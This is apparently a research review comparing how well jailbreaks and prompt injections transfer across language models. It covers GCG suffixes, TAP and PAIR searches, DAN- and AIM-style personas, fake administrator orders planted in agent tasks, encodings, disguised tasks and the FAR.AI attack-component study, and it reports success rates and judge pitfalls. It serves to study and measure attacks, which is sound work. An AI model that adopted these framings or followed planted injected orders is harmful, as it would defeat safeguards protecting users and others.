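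The researchers ran GCG on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, and placed the optimized tokens on both sides of the planted instruction. They either optimized tokens separately for each pair of user task and attacker goal, or used 18 training pairs to optimize a single set of tokens that could wrap around any instruction. To measure transfer, they took 20 task pairs, kept only the injections that had worked at least some of the time on Qwen3-4B, and tried them unchanged on seven other models, several times each. The percentages are the share of trials in which the agent carried out the planted instruction.

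| Model | Tokens made for each task | One set of tokens for all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | each under 2 | each under 2 |

Transfer drops much more outside the Qwen family than within it. Qwen3-235B has nearly 60 times as many parameters as the source model and still followed about a quarter of the injections, while GPT-5 mini followed almost none. Size alone doesn't explain this gap, which Hofer and colleagues attribute mainly to differences in architecture and training between families.

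The tokens made for all tasks did worse than the tokens made for each task on the source model, but better on every other model where they transferred at all. On Qwen3-32B they kept about three quarters of their source success rate, while the tokens made for each task kept two fifths. This fits the overfitting account of the 2023 results, because tokens that must work on 18 tasks at once can depend less on the details of any single prompt. They also take about 22 hours of computing per run, compared with an hour and a half for the tokens made for each task.

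The transfer rates for the Qwen family exclude injections that had failed on the source model, so they overstate what an attacker would get from a fresh batch. Over all 80 task pairs, GCG succeeded in 23% to 24% of trials on Qwen3-4B, compared with 47% to 61% when those failures were excluded. Some of the remaining success may not depend on the optimized tokens. On Qwen3-4B, a plain planted instruction without them worked in roughly 25% of trials in the messaging-app tasks and 20% in the banking tasks, though almost never in the other two settings.

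Hofer and colleagues also tested TAP, a natural-language attack in which one model writes injections, another scores the results, and a search keeps the most promising ones. It needs access only to the target's replies. On Qwen3-4B it succeeded in about 45% of trials, nearly twice the rate of GCG. The researchers report that the injections TAP found on small open models also failed almost completely to transfer to GPT-5, but they give no separate rate for TAP.

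The researchers' reading of the injections suggests why. On Qwen3-4B, TAP often succeeded immediately with fake administrator orders telling the agent to drop its current task. GPT-5 mostly ignored such orders and continued with the user's request. When the researchers ran TAP directly on GPT-5, the injections that worked looked like ordinary content, such as payment details on a bill, or like a step required to finish the user's task. Even these succeeded in only 4.5% to 4.7% of trials. GPT-5 often stopped the attack by asking the user a clarifying question.

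A readable injection can therefore be as specific to its target model as a gibberish one, at least in this setting. Hofer and colleagues cite a large public red-teaming competition in which 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen failed on every closed model. But they also cite Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), who used reinforcement learning to train a generator of injection suffixes. Hofer and colleagues describe these suffixes as transferable, with high success rates on several frontier models. Poor transfer to closed models may therefore be a limit of GCG with one small source model rather than of optimized suffixes in general. Hofer and colleagues note that optimizing on several source models at once might have improved transfer.

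### Reconciling the results

Ball and colleagues call suffix transfer surprising but well established, while Meade and colleagues found it inconsistent. Both descriptions fit the evidence, because transfer rates depend on several choices that vary between tests.

Model family is the clearest factor in the Qwen results, but sharing a pretrained model does not guarantee similar transfer. Vicuna v1.5 and Llama 2 Chat were built from the same pretrained model, yet the IRIS suffixes from Llama 3 worked on 82% of requests to Vicuna and 8% to Llama 2 Chat. Meade and colleagues contrasted the two models' later training, which used imitation for Vicuna and preference optimization for Llama 2 Chat. Qwen3 models share most of their later training as well as their tokenizer, and these tests have not separated the effects of those similarities.

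Newer models don't always resist attacks better. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 resisted nearly every attack better than the newer GPT-4o did, and the best single IRIS text worked more often on o3-mini than on the older o1-preview. Plain GCG does seem to work less well on later models. When run directly on each model, it did far worse on Llama 3 than on Llama 2. On GPT-3.5, a single suffix worked on 47.4% of requests in 2023 and on 20% in the later test, but the source models, the judge and probably the version of GPT-3.5 had changed, so the drop could have several causes.

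Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how many suffixes the attacker can try. A single suffix picked at random usually transfers badly, the best of fifty often transfers well to open models, and trying all fifty in turn does better still on any target where some of them work. A paper can report any of these results as "the transfer rate".

The results for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are the hardest to interpret. Hofer and colleagues attacked these 2025 models for prompt injection, using plain GCG suffixes optimized on one small source model. A rate below 2% in that test doesn't show that newer models have become resistant to suffixes, since one would expect such a rate even if they were no harder to jailbreak than GPT-4o. Plain GCG had already fallen to 2% on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in an ordinary jailbreak test, and the IRIS loss raised that to 22%. The two studies tested different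 closed models, and neither tried suffixes made with the IRIS loss on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

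## How well do persona, fiction and framing jailbreaks transfer?

A persona or a story should transfer between models more easily than a suffix does, since it doesn't depend on one tokenizer or, usually, on one model's gradients. That doesn't explain why the same prompt would work on a second model. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave the explanation that later work most often repeats. They argue in *Jailbroken* that training leaves chat models with two flaws, competing objectives and mismatched generalization, which NIST also lists, and that readable jailbreaks exploit one or both.

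### Two flaws that chat models could share

An attacker can set a model's pretraining and instruction-following against its training to refuse, a conflict called competing objectives. For example, the attacker tells the model to begin its answer with cheerful agreement. The model obeys because its training penalized it for refusing harmless instructions. It is then unlikely to refuse, because pretraining text that opens with agreement rarely turns into a refusal. GCG optimizes tokens to get the same kind of opening that this attack requests directly.

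To test this account, Wei and colleagues changed one detail of an attack at a time. They used 32 requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming material and read the replies by hand. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of the requests when told to open agreeably, 6% when told to open with "Hello!", and 3% when given the request alone. It gave harmful answers to 25% when told not to use the usual wording of a refusal, and to none when those instructions were reversed. The differences between each attack and its altered version are only five and eight answers, but both are in the direction the account predicts.

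The DAN persona ("Do Anything Now"), which spread on social media soon after ChatGPT's release, uses both parts of this mechanism. It combines dense instructions for playing a character with a request that the model begin its answers with the character's name.

Mismatched generalization arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. For example, in an attack that used Base64 encoding, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, and 91% of its replies were too confused to classify. Wei and colleagues concluded that GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't read the encoding. An attack of this kind therefore transfers only to models with the skill it requires, so a more capable model can be easier to break.

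Both flaws come from the usual order of training, broad pretraining followed by much narrower safety training, rather than from one model's weights. Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not fix either flaw, because the training objective still trades safety off against staying close to the pretrained model, and safety training has to cover each new capability.

That is a reason to expect every instruction-following model to be open to some readable attack, though not necessarily to the same text. Wei and colleagues noted that the principles behind attacks on GPT-3 also worked on GPT-4, but some prompts needed changing. They could confirm their account only indirectly, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep their models' weights private. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats the two flaws as a prominent hypothesis, and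 the reasons why safeguards fail as poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes a test of the second flaw that combines attacks a model resists individually to see whether they work together.

### The prompts people shared in 2023

In the 2023 study *"Do Anything Now"*, Xinyue Shen and colleagues collected jailbreaks from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. The most effective ones succeeded on about 95% or more of requests to both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and some had been online for over 100 days. Prompts can stay online long after they stop working, so time online is an upper limit on how long these jailbreaks remained effective.

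Wei and colleagues tested four role-play prompts on models from two companies, sending the same text to each model. The prompts were the four most popular on jailbreakchat.com, a site where users shared and voted on jailbreaks, as of 13 April 2023. Three of the prompts had these success rates, in percent of the 32 requests.

| What the attacker sent | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
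| Plain request | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| AIM persona | 97 | 75 | 0 |
| "Developer mode" persona | 78 | 53 | 0 |
| "Developer mode" persona that first rants about the rules | 97 | 50 | 9 |
| Any of 28 attacks works | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The fourth, a villain persona called Evil Confidant, failed on every request to GPT-4 and to Claude.

The personas carried over between OpenAI's two models, with some loss, and hardly at all to Anthropic's. Readability clearly didn't guarantee transfer. The sample is small, but AIM did much the same on 317 new requests, with 86% on GPT-4 and none on Claude. Wei and colleagues point to evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role play. Claude even refused a harmless request when they put it inside these personas, so it seems to have learned to reject the framing itself. (They write that every role-play attack scored 0% on Claude, but their own table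 has the 9% above, or about three requests.)

Claude was still easy to jailbreak by other means. The strongest attack combined an agreeable opening, a ban on refusal phrases, Base64 and several formatting demands, and it succeeded on 94% of requests to GPT-4 and 81% of requests to Claude. It did not work on GPT-3.5 Turbo, apparently because that model couldn't follow such complicated instructions. The personas, by contrast, worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but did not transfer to Claude.

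### Personas evolved on one model and tried on others

The people who wrote those personas aimed them at ChatGPT, but nobody recorded how much trial and error went into each. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) controlled the trial and error by using an automated search. The search started from 35 descriptions of characters in novels and films, with names and plot details removed. In each of 40 rounds, a language model blended five pairs of personas and reworked five others, and the search kept the 35 that drew the fewest refusals to 200 harmful requests. The personas contain no specific request and go into the system prompt, so an attacker can add one to any request or to another jailbreak.

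They ran this search once on GPT-4o-mini and once on GPT-4o, using only the models' replies, and then tried the winning personas unchanged on other models. The tests used 520 requests from AdvBench and 1,200 from another benchmark, TrustLLM. The last column of the table adds the persona to PAP, an existing attack that rewrites a request as a persuasive appeal. Each cell gives the percentage without the persona and then with it.

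| Source → target | Refusals, AdvBench | Refusals, TrustLLM | Harmful replies, AdvBench | Harmful replies with PAP, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini → GPT-4o | 99.2 → 1.5 | 90.9 → 18.6 | 3.7 → 4.8 | 54.6 → 71.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini → Qwen2.5-14B | 99.6 → 24.6 | 87.6 → 37.1 | 0.2 → 9.6 | 59.8 → 80.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini → Llama 3.1 8B | 99.6 → 87.5 | 93.4 → 74.7 | 4.6 → 5.6 | 49.3 → 80.5 |
| GPT-4o → DeepSeek-V3 | 98.7 → 62.7 | 84.4 → 29.1 | 1.9 → 3.3 | 48.9 → 63.6 |

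The persona cut refusals dramatically on GPT-4o and by a large amount on Qwen and DeepSeek, but on its own it was barely a jailbreak. GPT-4o refused almost no AdvBench requests, yet it gave harmful replies to only 4.8% of them, about one point more than without the persona. It mostly dodged the requests without openly declining. On TrustLLM, harmful replies rose more, by 17 points on Qwen and 12 on Llama, but the rise on Qwen was still much smaller than the fall in refusals. Counting refusals therefore overstates the persona's success, as it did for GCG.

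Adding the persona to PAP raised the rate of harmful replies on AdvBench by 15 to 31 points, depending on the target. The increase was largest on Llama 3.1, even though the persona alone reduced refusals least on that model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the personas weaken refusal and leave the model open to whatever else is in the prompt. They take the results across models as a sign of a fundamental weakness in refusal rather than a quirk of one model. The difference between Qwen and Llama suggests that models share this weakness to different degrees.

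GPT-4o was both a source and a target, so transferring a persona to it can be compared with rerunning the search on it. The persona evolved on GPT-4o cut its TrustLLM refusals to 2.2%, compared with 18.6% for the one evolved on GPT-4o-mini. With PAP on AdvBench, the two personas produced 71.2% and 71.0% harmful replies. Fixed-prompt transfer was therefore nearly as good as method transfer for this pair, though both are OpenAI models and might be expected to have a lot in common. Zhang and colleagues didn't rerun the search on Llama, so its high refusal rate could mean that the persona suited it badly or that no persona works well on it.

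The best of the 35 fictional characters used as starting personas cut GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate on TrustLLM to 34.5%, but the lowest rate any of them reached on GPT-4o was 92.0%, no lower than with no persona. These ordinary character descriptions were readable but still didn't transfer to the larger model. The evolved personas did, so the search must have found something the starting ones lacked.

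All of this assumes the attacker can write the system prompt. Developers who pay for direct access to a model can, but people using an ordinary chat app usually can't. When Zhang and colleagues moved the starting personas to the end of the user's message, the lowest refusal rate on GPT-4o-mini rose from 34.5% to 50.5%.

### Sixty-seven building blocks and four companies

The largest recent test of readable attacks on commercial models comes from FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) broke jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks with four roles. They adapted most of the blocks from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and came up with a few themselves.

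- 23 core strategies carry the harmful request, for example by presenting it as the missing part of a fictional document.
- 21 augmentations support a core strategy, such as a persona or a false claim of authority.
- 17 transforms change the form of the text, through an encoding, a translation or a picture of the words.
- 6 follow-ups are fixed messages that the attacker sends after the model's first reply.

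A complete attack consists of one core strategy, any number of augmentations, at most one transform and an optional follow-up, which allows more than 100 million combinations. The researchers drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500. Both sets covered the 23 core strategies evenly, so the red-teamer's skill went into choosing what to add to them. The 500 were not tuned to any particular model.

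An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber. Each domain had 72 requests, and the researchers filtered the attacks in stages to save money. An attack that worked on at least half of eight requests in a domain went on to 24 new ones, and if it worked on half of those, to all 72. Three automated scorers had to agree that a reply complied, was on topic and contained enough of the harmful detail. Compared with human labels on 600 replies, the combined scorers wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones, so the counts are probably too low.

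| Model (developer) | Universal attacks among 1,000 random | Universal attacks among 500 expert-built |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 |

FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), adds the two columns to get 448 for Grok and 249 for Gemini. The totals don't show how much expertise mattered. On Grok, about 6% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 77% of the expert-built ones. On Gemini, the shares were about 2% and 46%.

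Timm and colleagues don't report how many individual attacks worked on both Grok and Gemini. If 385 of the same 500 texts worked on Grok and 231 on Gemini, at least 116 must have worked on both. That is at least half of the texts that worked on Gemini, but a text could be universal for explosives on one model and for cyber on the other. None of the 500 texts was universal on the other two models, which came from two other companies.

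Weak baselines don't explain the pattern. With ten tries at each of the 360 plain requests, Grok complied with only 15, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol with one each, and Claude with none. Defences outside the model may explain part of it. Anthropic's service blocked every plain request before Claude generated a reply, and OpenAI's blocked at least 80% of the biological and cyber ones. All four services blocked most plain biological requests, and the random search found no universal biological attack on any of them. Claude might therefore have the same weakness as Grok, but with a filter that blocks the attacks before they reach it. Input filtering explains less about GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI blocked under 20% of plain requests in the other three domains and the attacks still failed there. Screening of the model's replies may have stopped some of those attacks.

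Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol may still have complied with some requests despite the zeros, because an attack that worked on 60% of the requests in a domain would count as a failure. Timm and colleagues also left out GCG and attacks that adapt to the target's replies, because of cost. Adaptive attacks have succeeded more often against these companies' models, at least on an easier measure. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes a test of 15 closed models in which attackers reframed their requests over several turns. The attacks succeeded 11% to 16% of the time on Claude models and nearly 25% on GPT-5.4. Role-play and persona prompts were one of five strategies that accounted for most of the results, and every strategy worked much better on some models than on others.

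### Which building blocks carry over

Timm and colleagues measured each block's contribution by comparing the success rate of random attacks that contained it with the rate of those that did not. The five blocks that the red-teamer favoured most all raised the success rate, while the five that appeared in the random attacks but not in the expert ones had no effect or lowered it.

The report also charts how the effect of a block varies between models and domains. Three techniques raised success consistently, and three helped only in some models or domains. This suggests that some framings are broadly useful and others depend on the target. The chart covers only models on which the researchers found universal jailbreaks, so it can't show whether any technique has even a small effect on Claude or GPT-5.6 Sol. Six examples out of 67 also can't show how common broadly useful framings are.

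Timm and colleagues found that the success rates of the random and expert-built attacks rose and fell together across the ten combinations of two models and five domains, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The red-teamer mostly made further use of weaknesses that random search had already found. A model's exposure in a given domain therefore seems to depend largely on the model and its safeguards, rather than on who builds the attack.

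### Copied prompts and rewritten ones

Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the public prompts they collected. They reasoned that companies patch the exact prompts that circulate widely, so copies are "expected to be less effective", while the underlying mechanism still transfers when someone uses it in a new prompt. If this is right, the failure of public prompts would be poor evidence that a model is safe.

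Their results support the second half of this claim for some models. Blocks built on publicly known ideas broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hundreds of times. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), adds that a person could find the material for some of these attacks with about fifteen minutes of searching. But newly written blocks that used the same mechanisms produced no universal attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

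The first half is an assumption. The researchers never tested the original public prompts alongside their rewritten versions, so they can't say whether or how much the rewriting helped. Unlike the public prompts, their attacks also combined several techniques at once. A direct test would send each public prompt and a rewritten version that uses the same mechanism to the same models, with the same requests, and compare success rates.

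Older evidence on patching is mixed. The role-play prompt AIM was among the most popular on a public jailbreak site when Wei and colleagues tested it, and it still worked on three quarters of requests to GPT-4, so being public had not been enough to get it blocked. Claude v1.3, however, rejected role play so broadly that it refused harmless requests as well, and a newly written persona would probably also have failed. Training a model against a whole framing blocks new prompts that use it as well as copies of known ones.

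The closest thing to a controlled test of rewriting is in the persona study by Zhang and colleagues, who had GPT-4o paraphrase their evolved personas as a possible defence. On AdvBench, refusals rose from 1.3% to 30.2% on GPT-4o-mini and from 0.8% to 26.7% on GPT-4o, compared with about 99% on both models without a persona. Most of the effect survived the new wording, which fits the idea that the attack depends mostly on its mechanism. Paraphrasing still weakened the attack, presumably because the search had fitted the original wording to those models and nobody had patched against it. If so, whether a reworded prompt works better than an exact copy would depend on how much the developer has done to block the copy.

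## Which kind transfers better when both are tested on the same models?

Most of the tests described so far tried one kind of jailbreak at a time, and their success rates can't be compared directly. Huang and colleagues tested GCG suffixes on GPT-4o, while Wei and colleagues tested the AIM persona on GPT-3.5 Turbo, with different requests and judges. A fair comparison has to test both kinds with the same models, requests, judge, number of tries and access to the target. It also has to measure how often plain requests succeed under those conditions.

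### Access, tries and reply length

PAIR and TAP adjust their prompts to the target's replies, while a transferred suffix is fixed before the target receives it. Mazeika and colleagues call these conditions query access and no access. If PAIR beats a transferred suffix, the reason may be feedback from the target rather than the readability of PAIR's prompts.

One way around this is to freeze the readable prompts as well. Mazeika and colleagues ran TAP against GPT-4 and sent the final prompts unchanged to the other models. Like a transferred suffix, those prompts were produced without access to Gemini or Claude.

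The number of tries matters even without an attack. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* measured how often plain harmful requests succeeded at least once in a given number of tries. On Vicuna 7B the rate was 58% in 5 tries, 83% in 15, 94% in 36 and 98% in 80. On GPT-4o it only rose from 7% to 11%. An attack that takes 80 tries to succeed on 91% of requests to Vicuna looks strong but has done worse than repeating the question. (The example is real: ReNeLLM, in which a language model rewrites the request and nests it in another task, got exactly that rate.)

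Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens the target model generates could change the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30% when the judge looks for refusal phrases, presumably because a longer reply has more room for one to appear. Earlier papers used different lengths, so they consider those papers' success rates impossible to compare. They fixed the length at 512 tokens and replaced the refusal-phrase judge.

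### How much the judge can change

Mazeika and colleagues tested judges on three kinds of reply that are hard to classify: ones that refuse at first and then comply, random harmless paragraphs, and harmful answers to some other request. The refusal-phrase rule that came with AdvBench classified 45%, 28% and 35% of them correctly, so it counted more than 70% of the harmless paragraphs as successful jailbreaks. An early version of Llama Guard was right on 99% of the harmless paragraphs but only 51% of the replies that started with a refusal. HarmBench's own judge, a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, was right on at least 93% of each set, but its developers also designed the sets.

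*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* independently checked that judge against hand-labelled replies. On replies from undefended models, the judge matched the hand labels 82% of the time, compared with 81% for a judge based on GPT-4 and about 70% for two smaller fine-tuned judges. The paper deliberately included experiments whose automatic labels looked doubtful, so agreement on ordinary replies would probably be higher. Even so, judge error could easily account for a five-point gap between two attacks.

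Using the same judge for search and scoring can also bias the comparison. PAIR and TAP use a judge during their search to decide which prompts are promising. Mazeika and colleagues point out that the original papers on both attacks used the same judge to score the final results, so the search could have found prompts that fool the judge. GCG's search minimizes a loss and uses no judge. HarmBench reserves one judge for testing and supplies a different one for attacks to use during their search.

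Lin and colleagues devised an attack that replaces neutral words in a request with near-synonyms. On GPT-4, it got replies without refusal phrases for 97.7% of requests. The rate fell to 63.6% when success also required GPT-4 to judge the reply harmful.

### The 2024 results on closed models

HarmBench was the first large comparison to test suffixes and readable jailbreaks in one pipeline. Mazeika and colleagues optimized GCG suffixes jointly on four open models, two sizes each of Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna. For human jailbreaks, they used a fixed set of DAN-style prompts that people had shared online. The rates below are percentages over HarmBench's 200 standard requests.

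| Target model | Plain request | Transferred GCG | Human jailbreaks | Frozen TAP prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 16.5 | 45.6 | 25.9 | 79.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 35.0 | 55.8 | 2.7 | 60.3 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 10.0 | 14.0 | 3.9 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 7.0 | 21.0 | 1.5 | 81.9 |
| Claude 1 | 1.5 | 11.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
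| Gemini Pro | 11.5 | 15.6 | 11.1 | 32.7 |

Transferred suffixes beat the human jailbreaks on every model in the table. The human jailbreaks did clearly better than a plain request on only one of the seven models, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and much worse on three of the others. These rates are averages over all the prompts in each set, so a single good prompt could have beaten its group's average, as the best of 50 suffixes did in the tests by Huang and colleagues. Still, a popular jailbreak picked at random in 2024 would usually have worked less well on GPT-4 than a direct request.

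The frozen TAP prompts are also readable, but their results are nearly the reverse. They raised the rate on GPT-4 Turbo by 75 points over the baseline, against 14 for the suffixes. Much of that lead exists because TAP wrote them against GPT-4. Gemini Pro is the better test of transfer between companies, and there the TAP prompts gained 21 points and the suffixes 4. On Claude 1 the suffixes did better, at 11% against zero for the TAP prompts. Anthropic's and Google's services had filters that the researchers couldn't switch off, so the Claude and Gemini results reflect both the models' own refusals and what the filters blocked.

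TAP did worse when run afresh on GPT-4 Turbo (41.7%) than the frozen prompts did (81.9%), probably because a weaker judge guided the search. The frozen prompts came from a run with GPT-4 as the judge, while the fresh runs used Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, to save money. The fresh runs had the advantage of feedback from the target, but the better judge seems to have outweighed it.

Mazeika and colleagues also trained a model to refuse GCG suffixes, using a pool of suffixes that they kept updating to attack the latest version of the model. Neither transferred suffixes nor suffixes that GCG optimized directly on the finished model worked on any of the standard requests, so testing with GCG alone would have made the model look almost perfectly safe. The frozen TAP prompts still worked on 66.8% of requests and TAP run directly on the model worked on 76.5%, compared with 1% for plain requests.

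### GCG against PAIR from the same source model

HarmBench's suffixes and TAP prompts came from different source models. Lin and colleagues removed that difference by developing both GCG suffixes and PAIR prompts on Llama 2 7B Chat, then testing them on other models. Using the 520 AdvBench requests, they measured the percentage of replies without a refusal phrase and the average harm score that GPT-3.5 gave the replies, from 1 (harmless) to 5.

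| Target model | GCG, no refusal (%) | PAIR, no refusal (%) | GCG, harm score | PAIR, harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 1.4 | 56.2 | 1.05 | 1.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.7 | 67.3 | 1.05 | 2.42 |
| Vicuna 13B | 92.3 | 79.6 | 3.23 | 1.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 96.1 | 81.8 | 3.24 | 2.29 |
| GPT-4 | 27.2 | 85.6 | 1.80 | 2.16 |
| o1-preview | 43.3 | 72.1 | 1.53 | 1.77 |

PAIR's prompts transfer more consistently than GCG's suffixes when success is measured by refusals. PAIR's success rate ranged from 56% to 86% across the six models, while GCG's ranged from almost zero on the two Llama models to over 90% on Vicuna and Mistral. Lin and colleagues attribute PAIR's consistency to the readability of its prompts.

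The harm scores take much of this back. On Llama 2 13B, 56% of PAIR's replies contained no refusal phrase, yet the average score was 1.52. If that average covers all the replies, as the near-minimum scores for GCG suggest, at most 13% of them can have scored 5:

largest possible share of 5s = (average − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.52 / 4 = 13%

The same calculation gives at most 29% for PAIR on GPT-4 and 20% for GCG, so PAIR's 58-point lead on one measure becomes a small lead on the other. Many of the replies to PAIR's prompts were presumably polite and on topic but useless to an attacker. On Vicuna and Mistral, where both attacks mostly avoided refusals, GCG drew much more harmful replies. PAIR leads clearly on both measures only on Llama 3.1.

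The result also depends on which requests the researchers sent. On MaliciousInstruct, a second set of 100 requests, GCG reached 87% on GPT-4 and PAIR reached 91%. On o1-preview, GCG did better, with 72% to PAIR's 54%. The comparison doesn't include rates for requests sent without a jailbreak, so GCG's rates may have risen on the second set partly because those requests were easier to get answered anyway.

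To keep the main comparison simple, Lin and colleagues also tested weaker versions of both attacks, leaving out PAIR's separate judge and using only one source model for GCG. In the 2023 experiment, adding a second family of source models had greatly improved GCG's transfer to Claude 1, so these simplifications probably weakened GCG more than PAIR.

### Is it the readable text or the search?

PAIR and GCG differ in how they search as well as in how readable their prompts are. PAIR uses a conversation between models, while GCG uses gradients to guide its search, so comparing the two doesn't show which difference affects transfer. It would help to keep the search the same and change only its starting text.

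*Jailbreaking with Universal Multi-Prompts* (Hsu, Su and Chen, 2025) presents a method called JUMP. An attacker model proposes the next words of a prompt, and the search keeps the words that lower the same loss GCG uses. The search averages that loss over several requests to produce a set of prompts meant to work on requests not used in the search.

To measure how natural the prompts looked, they used perplexity, a standard measure of how much a text surprises a language model:

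perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens) )

A perplexity of 30 means that the model's prediction of each token was, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 30 equally likely tokens. A gibberish suffix has a much higher perplexity than ordinary prose.

Starting from scratch and with no readability constraint, JUMP succeeded on 47% of new requests to Llama 2 7B Chat within ten tries, as judged by Llama Guard 2. AdvPrompter, which trains a model to write more natural suffixes, succeeded on 6%. JUMP's prompts had a perplexity of 977, compared with 160 for AdvPrompter's. On Mistral 7B, an easier target, AdvPrompter did slightly better (95% against 91%) with far more natural text.

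Hsu and colleagues then added a step that favours low-perplexity words, and the ten-try success rate fell by more than ten points on both Llama models they tested. The drop would make sense if favouring fluent text leaves the search fewer tokens to choose from.

When Hsu and colleagues started their search method, JUMP, from a hand-written AutoDAN jailbreak, it mostly achieved higher success rates and lower perplexity together. Starting from their own hand-written templates worked even better on the harder models. To find out how much the search itself contributed, they ran three search methods from the same three sets of starting templates. All three tended to do best with the templates Hsu and colleagues had designed, and JUMP was not consistently ahead. It beat GPTFuzzer, which mutates hand-written prompts, on Llama 3 8B but lost to it on Llama 2 7B.

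So the benefit came from a particular framing that a person thought of, not from fluency alone. These are success rates on the model the search was attacking, so they measure how easily a jailbreak can be found, not how well it transfers. The transfer results from Huang and colleagues point the same way, though, since AutoDAN did much better than GCG on GPT-4o whichever loss they used.

A prompt framing that works well on one model can be a poor starting point on another. In Mazeika and colleagues' tests, AutoDAN had full access to each open model. It succeeded on 97.5% of standard requests to Orca 2 7B, against 56% for GCG. On Llama 2 7B Chat, it succeeded on 0.5%, against 34.5% for GCG. The hand-written jailbreaks in the same study also almost never worked on Llama 2 Chat. If Meta's training taught the model to reject that style of prompt, AutoDAN is at a disadvantage because its search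 starts from one.

### Nineteen attacks on the same six models

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* covers more kinds of readable attack than any of the comparisons above. It tests 19 attacks and the unmodified requests on six models, using 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, and HarmBench's judge scores the results. The attacker could write only the user's message. Each request got 15 tries for suffix attacks, 5 for personas and for style instructions, 36 for disguised tasks and 80 for attacks in which a language model writes the prompt. A request counted as a success if any try worked.

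The GCG tests used five suffixes: two published by Zou and colleagues, a new one optimized on Vicuna 7B, and two optimized on Llama 2 7B. The table below leaves out those two models because some of the suffixes came from them. Each cell gives the success rate in percent and, in brackets, the difference in percentage points from plain requests with the same number of tries.

| Attack | Tries | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
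|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffixes | 15 | 40 (+18) | 99 (+43) | 15 (+8) | 2 (−3) |
| DSN, a suffix attack that also suppresses refusals | 15 | 30 (+8) | 94 (+38) | 13 (+6) | 2 (−3) |
| Adaptive, a template plus an optimized suffix | 15 | 100 (+78) | 100 (+44) | 9 (+2) | 44 (+39) |
| Ban on refusal phrases | 5 | 46 (+30) | 92 (+46) | 38 (+31) | 8 (+3) |
| DAN persona | 5 | 57 (+41) | 33 (−13) | 0 (−7) | 1 (−4) |
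| AIM persona | 5 | 33 (+17) | 2 (−44) | 0 (−7) | 0 (−5) |
| SequentialBreak, a disguised task | 36 | 100 (+74) | 100 (+37) | 98 (+90) | 60 (+54) |
| CodeAttack, a disguised task | 36 | 100 (+74) | 100 (+37) | 97 (+89) | 24 (+18) |
| Translation into nine languages | 36 | 88 (+62) | 95 (+32) | 0 (−8) | 0 (−6) |
| ReNeLLM | 80 | 91 (+64) | 95 (+28) | 87 (+76) | 12 (+3) |
| TAP, run on each target | 80 | 33 (+6) | 78 (+11) | 36 (+25) | 17 (+8) |

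GCG suffixes succeeded on 15% of requests to GPT-4o, eight points above the baseline of asking directly. With 100 requests per condition, the standard error of that difference is about 4 points if the two runs are independent, so the suffixes may have had a small effect or none. On Claude Sonnet 4, they did no better than asking directly.

The personas did worse than the suffixes on both of those models. GPT-4o answered seven of the plain requests at least once in five tries, but none of them with the DAN or AIM persona attached. The researchers think safety training against fixed personas is the likely cause, so they dropped the category from their later tests. These personas were copied from a 2023 study and placed in the user's message. Zhang and colleagues sharply cut GPT-4o's refusals by putting evolved personas in the system prompt, so other personas can work against that model.

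SequentialBreak hides the harmful request in a longer series of prompts, such as a question bank or a game. It worked on 98% of requests to GPT-4o and 60% of those to Claude Sonnet 4. It is a fixed template with three variants that nobody optimized on either model, yet it beat TAP, which had 80 queries per request to adapt its prompts to the target.

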